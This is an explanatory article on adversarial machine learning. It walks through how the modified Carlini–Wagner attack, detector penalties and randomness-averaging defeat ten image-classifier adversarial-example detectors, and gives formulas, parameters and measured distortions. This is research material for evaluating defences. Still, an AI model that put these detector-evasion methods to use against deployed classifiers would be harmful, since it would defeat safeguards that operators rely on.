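# Evading adversarial-example detectors: the modified Carlini–Wagner attack and backward pass differentiable approximation

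## Classifiers, detectors and what the attacker knows

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Many later defences aimed to make the classifier label such inputs correctly. That proved very hard, and some researchers turned to detectors, which only have to reject inputs that look manipulated. Detector evasion means making inputs that fool the classifier and get past the detector.

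### Classifiers and gradients

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The usual scale runs from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole network as a chain of functions with one last function, softmax, at the end. What goes into softmax is a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

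pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs "cat", the class with the highest probability and therefore also the highest logit.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per picture. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and a classifier typically receives each photograph as 150,528 numbers.

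Engineers train a network by computing how its error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how some chosen quantity L would change if each input number changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient of L with respect to the input, which has one entry per input number. L might be the logit of a wrong class, or a loss that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right class.

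Getting this gradient takes two passes through the network. On the forward pass the network computes its output from the input, and the software stores the intermediate values. On the backward pass an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the output and works back to the input, multiplying the derivatives of the successive steps. For a network with two layers, where the first turns the input x into h and the second turns h into the logits z, this gives

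∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h · ∂h/∂x

One backward pass computes every entry of the gradient, however many inputs there are. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), this typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function. Estimating the gradient by changing one input at a time would take more than 150,000 forward passes for a single ImageNet picture. However, the gradient is a product, so if one factor is zero, the whole gradient is zero.

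### Adversarial examples and how to find them

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class and changes the input until the classifier outputs that class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as a success. Targeted attacks are harder, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses only targeted attacks to test ten detection methods.

A change to a picture is slight if its distortion, meaning its size under a chosen measure, is small. L2 distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any single number. The two measures can rank changes differently. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about 3% of the 0-to-1 scale, gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.03 and an L2 distortion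 of about 1.7. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change under L-infinity but the smaller one under L2. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, but if the distortion is small enough on either, the altered picture will usually look the same as the original.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter to a network because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays at ε. With ε at 0.007 and 150,528 inputs, the sum rises by about 1,050m. The paper reports changing an ImageNet classifier's answer by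 shifting each input by 0.007 in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. That shift is the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image as that network received it.

Their method takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones, and after each it returns to the allowed distortion. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

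xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where L is the classifier's loss on the correct class, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection, the return to the allowed region. For an L-infinity limit the projection is just clipping. If the limit is 8/255 and the step 2/255, a pixel that moves the same way four times from its original value has used up its allowance, and clipping cancels a fifth step. A targeted attack uses the loss on the target class and subtracts the step where the formula adds it.

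Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD has become a standard test. It remains highly effective against networks with no special training. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report on a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on unaltered test images to 0% under a set of strong attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

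### What a detector adds

A detector computes a number for each input, the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, the system rejects the input and gives no classification. In *Learning to Verify*, for example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network, the verifier, on the same classes as the classifier, and define the score as 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier outputs "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the verifier gives it 0.05, the score is 0.95 and the picture looks suspicious. Other detectors base the score on the activity of the classifier's inner layers, the statistics of the pixels, or how much the answer varies when the network runs with some randomness added.

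Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose a threshold that 95% of natural images score below, so their detector wrongly rejects about one natural image in twenty. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate inputs. Describing a detector therefore requires both its true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of natural inputs it flags.

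A single accuracy figure does not show the difference. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. The first two rows of the table are invented examples that show how this can happen. The other two rows use rates that Carlini and Wagner measured, scaled to 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural inputs.

| Detector | Adversarial inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Natural inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Correct decisions (of 2,000) |
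|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, cautious | 200 | 0 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Invented, trigger-happy | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 | 810 | 280 | 1,530 (76.5%) |
| Li and Li's detector, first stage, MNIST | 620 | 370 | 1,250 (62.5%) |

An operator could add a detector that misses most attacks to almost any system, provided it doesn't reject legitimate inputs, but a detector that often rejects them would be unusable. Li and Li's design is a chain of simple classifiers that rejects an input if any one of them flags it, so false positives accumulate along the chain. The first stage had a false positive rate of 37%, and the full chain reached 92%.

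Testing on equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs also makes a detector look better than it would in use, where attacks are normally rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, a detector with the rates in the third row would catch 81 attacks but also reject 2,772 natural images. This is why papers such as *NeuroTrace* (2026) report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

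### Three levels of knowledge

How well a detector does depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases:

- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker has the classifier and does not know that a detector exists.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker knows the detection scheme and all its parameters, and can use them to fool classifier and detector together.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows the design and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

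An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets, so the term covers both perfect and limited knowledge. Security researchers also classify attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box as full knowledge of the system, black-box as little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send it queries, and gray-box as everything in between. An attacker with zero knowledge of the detector may still know everything about the classifier, so zero knowledge is not the same as black-box.

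A detector's success can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining a digit classifier with one extra class for adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner generated by attacking the original classifier. When they attacked the retrained classifier directly, with full knowledge of it, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

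In the limited-knowledge test of Grosse's detector, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and gave the attacker access to only one of the two. Adversarial examples made against that network fooled the other 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Undefended networks were fooled at the same rate with an average distortion of 5.1, so hiding the parameters gave the detector almost no protection. The attack works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a change that fools one network can fool another trained on different data.

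Researchers judge detectors mainly at the level of perfect knowledge. Part of the reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow the defender to keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the design of the defence. A secret must be easy for the defender to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system.

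Another reason is that extra knowledge can only help an attacker, so a detector that withstands every attack made with full knowledge also withstands weaker attackers. Withstanding weaker attackers does not imply withstanding stronger ones, as the 98.5% figure above shows. Carlini and colleagues call defence against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner included that case in the 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even there. The pair now regret not having said so and ask others to stop citing the study to justify evaluating only against an unaware attacker.

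A full-knowledge test measures the worst case, which is usually the figure that matters for a defence against deliberate attack. Real attackers, however, may seldom have full knowledge. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. It also describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) whose actual opponents cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than using gradients. A full-knowledge test will not predict how often such attackers get through.

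By that measure, most detectors still do badly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four common detectors on CIFAR-10, building each detector's score into the attack, and the detectors accepted between 98% and 100% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. Their own verifier, trained against such attacks, accepted 57% under an L-infinity limit and about 96% under an L2 attack, a type not used in its training.

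Even with full knowledge, the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same input. A change that raises the logit for "truck" may also raise the detector score, and lowering that score may bring back the correct label. The attack that Carlini and Wagner built for classifiers therefore needs an extra term in its objective to account for the detector. One of the two models may also have no useful gradient. Some detectors, for example, take signs, apply thresholds or count things. The derivative of such a step is zero almost everywhere, and because backpropagation multiplies derivatives together, the whole product becomes zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces that derivative with the derivative of a similar smooth function.

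## Adding a detector penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective

The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier output a chosen class. The attacker minimises the sum of a distortion term and a classifier term. To evade a detector as well, the attacker can add a detector penalty that is large while the detector flags the picture. Carlini and Wagner used this method in their 2017 study of ten detectors, though some detectors needed different treatment.

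### The original attack

Call the original picture x, the altered one x′ and the target class t. The attacker wants the x′ closest to x that makes the classifier output t. That condition is hard to use directly, because a small step towards t usually leaves the classifier's answer unchanged and so gives no sign of progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss ℓ that falls gradually as the target class catches up with the others, and minimised

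‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the square of the L2 distortion, and the constant c sets the weight of the loss. For ℓ they chose the margin loss:

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ(x′) is the logit of class i, so the loss compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 1. If the attacker wants "truck", the loss is 4 − 1 = 3. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 1.5 and 3, truck has the highest logit and the difference is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

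The constant κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the attacker wants. With κ at 0, the loss reaches its minimum of 0 once the score for truck matches the score for cat, and further optimization can reduce the distortion instead. With κ at 5, the loss keeps falling until truck leads by 5. Such high-confidence adversarial examples need more distortion but are more likely to fool a second network as well, so Carlini and Wagner tried values up to 40.

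Every number in the altered picture also has to stay between 0 and 1. PGD ensures this by clipping after each step, but that can confuse optimisation methods that carry information over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots instead. If the search pushes a number well past 1, the clipped value stays at 1, the derivative is zero, and the search cannot tell that moving back would help. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variable. They searched over a new list of numbers w, which can take any value, and computed the picture from it:

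x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) stays between 0 and 1 and is always a valid image. A w of 0 gives a brightness of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The slope shrinks near the ends, from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.005 at w = 3, but never reaches zero. A brightness of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so in practice Carlini and Wagner scaled by slightly more than ½.

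The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distortion. Suppose that changing a single number by δ reduces truck's deficit from 3 to 3 − 6δ, so the answer flips at δ = 0.5. With κ at 0, the attacker minimises δ² + c · max(3 − 6δ, 0). If c is 0.1, the minimum is at δ = 0.3, because any further increase in δ adds more to the distortion term than it removes from the weighted loss. The search stops there, and the classifier still outputs "cat". Once c reaches 1/6, the minimum is at δ = 0.5 and the attack works.

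In a real network, too large a c also does harm, because the early steps then reduce the loss without limiting the distortion, and the search ends at a picture further from the original than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the distortion was greater. They therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c when the attack failed and lowering it when the attack succeeded. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. In 70% of cases, the distortion at the smallest working c was within 5% of the lowest they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

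Digital images store brightness values in 256 levels, so the last stage rounds every value to the nearest level. The attack's changes are often so small that rounding can make it fail. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one value at a time by one level until the attack worked again. This repair always worked. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### Why the loss uses logits

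The margin loss could compare probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions among seven losses. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets and the tanh variable, the probability version found an adversarial example 44% of the time, compared with 100% for the logit version.

If there are two classes and the target's logit is 14 below the other, softmax gives the target a probability of about 0.0000008. Raising the target's logit by 1 raises that probability only to about 0.000002, but when the two logits are equal, the same increase takes it from 0.5 to 0.73. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial example, so the target's probability stays flat for most of the path and then climbs steeply.

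No single c works well for a loss whose gradient varies this much in size. For one of the probability-based losses, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search, around a million, makes the distortion term negligible once the gradient grows. With logits, the gradient stays about the same size throughout the search, so one c can balance the two terms.

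Carlini and Wagner's main test case, defensive distillation, showed how much using logits matters. Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another, and the defensive version had the side effect of making the logits far larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Softmax then produced probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time in the defence's original tests, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used the logits, succeeded on every picture. Carlini's (2016) code, *nn robust attacks*, therefore requires a model that returns logits.

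A detector penalty must meet the same requirement. If it is almost flat in one region and steep in another, the attacker again has no good value for c.

### Treating the detector as one more class

Carlini and Wagner's slides for their 2017 study describe the general method as minimising the sum of the distance, the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. Researchers still test new detectors with such sums, though many now keep the distortion within a fixed limit instead of minimising it. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximises the classifier's loss on the correct class minus the detector's statistic, within an L-infinity limit. One of the four attacks in *GraphRectify* (2026) takes 40 projected steps using the margin loss plus a term that rewards images the detector labels clean.

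According to Carlini and Wagner, the hardest part is finding a differentiable detector loss that suits gradient descent. This was easiest for detectors that are themselves neural networks. Grosse and colleagues' detector was an extra class in the classifier, so the original attack applied to it unchanged. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on natural images and adversarial examples. Its single logit, Z_D, is positive when the network classifies an image as adversarial and negative when it classifies the image as natural.

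To attack the two networks together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function G with N + 1 classes, where N is the classifier's number of classes. The first N scores are the classifier's ordinary logits. The score of the extra class, "adversarial", is

G_N+1(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

If Z_D is above 0, the factor in brackets is above 1, so the extra class scores higher than the classifier's top class. G outputs the classifier's own answer when Z_D is below 0. An attacker can therefore run the original attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier, with "truck" as the target. If G outputs "truck", the classifier has labelled the picture a truck and the detector has not flagged it.

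The table follows an invented attack of this kind. The last column is the highest score among the classes other than truck, including "adversarial", minus truck's score. The margin loss reduces this difference.

| Logits for cat, dog, truck | Z_D | Score for "adversarial" | Output of G | Best rival minus truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | −0.5 | 2 | cat | 3 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 4.8 | adversarial | 1.8 |
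| 2, 1.5, 5 | 0.4 | 7 | adversarial | 2 |
| 2, 1.5, 5 | −0.3 | 3.5 | truck | −1.5 |

In the third row, the attacker has already fooled the classifier, but the loss is still 2 because the detector flags the picture. When truck has the highest logit, the "adversarial" logit exceeds it by Z_D times truck's logit, here 0.4 × 5 = 2. The attacker has to make this product negative, so if truck's logit is positive, Z_D must fall below 0.

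Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the two networks' logits, so the loss does not change by orders of magnitude during the search. But it works as described only if the largest class logit is positive, a condition the paper does not mention. Suppose the logits are −1, −3 and −4. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5, so G outputs "cat" even though the detector flags the picture, and if Z_D is −0.5, the extra class scores −0.5, so G outputs "adversarial" even though the detector accepts it. An attacker can meet the condition by adding the same constant to all the class logits, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

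Gong's detector recognised adversarial examples with 98% accuracy when the attacker ignored it, but the attack on G succeeded against it every time. The mean L2 distortion on MNIST was 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. Carlini and Wagner used the same function to completely defeat Metzen and colleagues' detector, a network that takes its input from the classifier's inner layers. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

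### A penalty on the density score

Some detectors compute a statistic instead of running a second network. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural pictures of a class occupy a small region among all possible pictures, and that adversarial examples usually fall outside it. They measured this in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the logits, where they expected the regions to have a simpler shape than in the raw pixels.

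Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that this layer produces for picture x. If the classifier labels x as class t, and X_t is the set of training pictures of that class, the detector's score is the kernel density estimate

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ_{s in X_t} exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

Each training picture contributes a number close to 1 if it lies near x in the hidden layer and close to 0 if it lies far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The detector flags pictures whose density is below a threshold. Feinman and colleagues' original formula includes a minus sign that Carlini and Wagner's paper and a later dissertation by Carlini omit. Without it, the density would grow with distance.

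To evade this detector, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to the objective:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − ε, 0 )

Taking the logarithm of the density helps avoid very small gradients, as using logits does for the classifier. For a class with one training picture and a σ of 1, the density is about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. At a distance of 3, the density's gradient is almost zero, so it gives the attacker little to follow. −log KDE is 1 at the shorter distance and 9 at the greater one, where its gradient is also larger.

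The max makes ℓ₂ a hinge penalty, which is positive while the density is too low and zero once the density is high enough. If ε is 2 and −log KDE is 9, the penalty is 7. When −log KDE falls to 2, the penalty becomes zero and the search can go back to reducing the distortion. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training pictures, so a successful adversarial example had a higher density than half of them.

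They solved the problem in two phases. They first ran the original attack with no penalty, which produced a picture that fooled the classifier but that the detector usually flagged. They then minimised the full objective, starting from that picture. This let them use one value of c for changing the label and another for getting past the detector. The order also suits the detector, which compares the picture with training pictures of its original class until the label changes. Making the picture look more like those doesn't help an attacker who wants a different label.

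Computing the density over the whole training set at every step would have been slow, so Carlini and Wagner used a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total. The attack produced undetected adversarial examples on MNIST, but it needed a mean distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes.

The goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector overlap to some extent. Feinman and colleagues plotted the density for a few MNIST digits during a simple iterative attack that did not target the detector. As the attack went on, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed no penalty because the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original image in 80% of cases, so no threshold could have separated the two groups usefully.

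Carlini's 2018 dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, suggests a reason for the gap between the two collections. The density detector works much like a classifier that compares each new picture with the nearest training pictures, and earlier research had found that a very similar classifier resists adversarial examples on MNIST.

### Detectors that use randomness

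Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector that measures how much the classifier's answer varies when part of the network is switched off at random. The technique, dropout, sets the output of each affected unit to zero with some probability, here one half. Engineers normally use dropout only in training. Feinman's detector keeps it on, runs the picture through the network L times and computes the uncertainty

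U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ F_r(x) ‖²

where F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from one random run. This is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "truck", U is 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged pictures with U above 0.02. On MNIST, this caught 96% of the adversarial examples from two weak attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of natural pictures. It also caught 75% of the adversarial examples from their own attack when that attack didn't account for the detector. The dissertation gives 95% for the same test on CIFAR-10.

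They first tried the extra-class construction, scoring the "adversarial" class as (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x), where τ is the threshold. It mostly failed, and according to Carlini the detector still caught 60% of the examples. U depends on the networks' probabilities, so it can be almost flat where the attacker needs a gradient, which is the same problem that made probabilities a poor choice in the original attack. If one random run gives "truck" a probability of 0.999999 and another gives "cat" the same probability, U is about 0.5, far above the threshold. But a small change to the picture hardly changes either run's probabilities, so it hardly changes U.

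The scale of U also causes a problem. Since U cannot be negative and τ is 0.02, the score for "adversarial" is always at least 98% of the largest logit. If that logit is 10, the "adversarial" score of a picture the detector accepts is between 9.8 and 10, while the scores for cat and dog may be much lower. The lead over "adversarial" is then at most 0.2, and the attacker cannot get a larger one by raising κ.

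Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped the detector's score from the objective. They drew K dropout patterns and kept them fixed, which gave K ordinary networks with logits Z¹ to Zᴷ. Then they added up the margin losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_j(x′), for j from 1 to K

Here ℓ_j is the usual margin loss computed with the logits Zʲ. The paper calls the formula an average, but it is a sum, which differs only by a factor of K that the search for c compensates for. If an image makes all K networks output "truck", and K is large enough, a new random network will very probably do the same. The attacker never computes U, but U tends to be small when the networks agree. This method is an early case of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defence's random choices.

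U can be high even when the runs agree on the label. If one run gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.55, with "cat" getting the rest, both output "truck", but U is about 0.1 and the detector flags the picture. An attacker can prevent this with a larger κ. If "truck" leads by 5 logits in both runs, its probability is above 0.99 in each, and U falls well below the threshold.

With the summed loss, 98% of the adversarial examples fooled both the classifier and the detector. The mean distortion on MNIST was 3.68. The method works because a picture that every random network confidently misclassifies fools both the classifier and the detector. Confident misclassification isn't enough to evade Gong's and Metzen's detectors, because their separate outputs may flag a picture however confidently the classifier labels it.

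### What evasion cost the attacker

The table gives the mean L2 distortion with and without each detector, for an attacker who knows the detector and its parameters. The percentages come from the distortions shown and differ slightly from some of the paper's rounded figures, such as the increase of about 10% for Gong's detector.

| Detector | Pictures | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
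|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong, separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Feinman, density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Feinman, dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Metzen, inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Feinman, dropout | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 | about 550% |

The last row is less certain than the others. The 1.1 comes from Carlini's dissertation, which describes it as a fivefold increase but doesn't give the baseline. It is about 6.5 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner measured on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The summary table in the 2017 paper gives an increase of only 95% for the same detector, which would mean a distortion of about 0.33.

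The sources also give different figures for the Grosse and Gong detectors on CIFAR-10, where neither team had claimed its detector worked. The paper's summary table lists increases of 8% and 24%, while the dissertation lists both as below 5%. All of these increases are small, and Carlini found that the two detectors could catch 70% of attacks there only by also flagging 40% of natural images.

Both texts say dropout required the largest distortion of any detector in the study. This is clearly true on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they report a larger distortion for the density detector (3.81) than for dropout (3.68).

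A percentage increase in distortion is a poor guide to whether people would notice the change. An L2 distortion of 1.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would change each of its 3,072 values by about 0.02, or 5 of the 256 brightness levels. Carlini describes the resulting images as indistinguishable from the originals. On MNIST, a distortion of 3.81 spread evenly over 784 pixels would change each pixel by about 35 levels. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and even the attack on the undefended network needed about 19 levels per pixel.

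The remaining five detectors in the study needed no penalty. Three used principal component analysis, which expresses a picture, or the output of one of the network's inner layers, as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The patterns are ordered by how much their weights vary across the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST pictures, which are almost always black in natural digits. Attacks often brighten them slightly. When Carlini and Wagner restricted their changes to the earlier patterns, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector no longer caught the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the detector found no difference between natural and adversarial pictures even without this restriction.

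Bhagoji and colleagues went further and gave the classifier only the first few patterns. Fooling the best version, which used 25 patterns, took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same small network with all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images.

Li and Li's blurring method replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square before classification. It stopped 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples made without accounting for the blur. Because averaging is differentiable, Carlini and Wagner could treat it as another layer and attack the combined network, with no increase in mean distortion. Two other defenses failed even against the unmodified attack: Li and Li's chain of classifiers, which applied principal component analysis to the network's inner layers, and a statistical test by Grosse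 and colleagues, which compares whole sets of images. The test could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

Carlini and Wagner set a demanding standard for evasion. They assumed a defender who would accept flagging up to half of all natural images, and made adversarial examples that such a detector would flag at most half the time, which is no better than guessing. A usable detector would need a false positive rate well below 1%, and therefore a much more lenient threshold. Evading that detector would take no more distortion than the table shows, and often less.

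Dropout held up best overall. An attacker who knows the weights cannot know which units the next run will switch off, so the attacker must make an image that fools many slightly different networks. This is nearly as hard as fooling a network whose weights are unknown. Carlini considers dropout the only one of the ten detectors that the attacks did not completely break, although they evaded it on CIFAR-10 with changes too small to see.

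## Fooling the classifier and the detector at the same time

Carlini and Wagner built the extra-class construction and the two-phase search for particular detectors. Their general method adds the losses of the two models. With a fixed distortion limit, the sum is

L(x′) = L_f(x′) + λ · L_g(x′)

The classifier loss L_f is small when the classifier outputs the target class, and the detector loss L_g is small when the detector accepts the picture. The constant λ (lambda) sets the weight of the detector loss. The attacker usually minimises the weighted sum with PGD. This works in principle for any detector with a usable gradient, but the result can depend heavily on λ and the choice of losses.

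### Choosing the weight

PGD needs no such weight against a classifier alone, because clipping enforces the distortion limit. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) points out that a detector brings the tuning problem back. There is no simple way to clip a picture back into the set that a detector accepts, so attackers usually add a term for evading the detector to the objective and search for a good weight λ.

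Suppose a picture has only two pixels. The change that lowers the classifier loss fastest is a = (2, 1), and the change that lowers the detector loss fastest is b = (−2, 1). Both changes increase the second pixel, but they move the first in opposite directions. Gradient descent on the classifier loss plus λ times the detector loss moves the picture along a + λb. The table shows how much each loss falls for three values of λ, treating both losses as linear. A negative number means the loss rises.

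| λ | Step | Fall in classifier loss | Fall in detector loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1.5, 1.25) | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (−6, 5) | −7 | 17 |

With λ at 1, the changes to the first pixel cancel, and the change to the second pixel helps fool both models. With λ at 0.25, the attack tends to end with a picture that fools the classifier but that the detector catches. With λ at 4, it tends to end with a picture that the detector accepts but the classifier labels correctly. If b were (−2, −1), the opposite of a, the step would be zero at λ = 1, and at any other λ it would help fool one model while making the other harder to fool.

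In the example, both losses fall only if λ is between 0.6 and about 1.67. If the detector's gradient became ten times larger later in the search, the range would move to between 0.06 and about 0.17, and a λ of 1 would no longer work. Bryniarski and colleagues note that in the worst case no single λ suits the whole search. They call the typical result perturbation waste, where the attack uses up the allowed distortion pushing the detector score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. The attack can also use up the distortion on fooling the classifier while the detector still flags the input.

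Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, measured how the weight on the detector term changes the attack's results on CIFAR-10. They mainly attacked a detector that compares a set of pictures with a set of natural ones and raises an alarm if the classifier's inner layers respond differently to the two. With a weight of 1, every picture fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 20% of sets of 300 pictures. With a weight of 32, 97% of the pictures fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6% of sets, close to the 5% false positive rate that the test allows. With a weight of 128, detection fell to 0.3%, but only 58% of the pictures still fooled the classifier. Testing a single weight could therefore have overstated the robustness of either the detector (at 1) or the classifier (at 128).

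The conflict between the two gradients can also grow during an attack. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between them for a detector with two parts. The first, recovery testing, tries to reconstruct the outputs of the classifier's earlier layers from its last inner layer and treats large errors as suspicious. The second measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the picture is slightly transformed. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. On natural pictures, the median cosine between the classifier's gradient and that of recovery testing was −0.03. On pictures that had already fooled the classifier, the median was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of them. The gradient of the detector's second part did not conflict with the classifier's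 in this way, with a median cosine of 0.09. A λ that suits the start of the search may therefore not suit the end.

Some recent evaluations nevertheless use a single fixed weight. The attack formula in *USAD* has no weight, which is the same as setting λ to 1. Its classifier term is a sum over all the pictures in a set, while the detector's statistic is a single number for the set. Unless the statistic grows as fast as the sum, the detector has less influence on the search when the set is larger.

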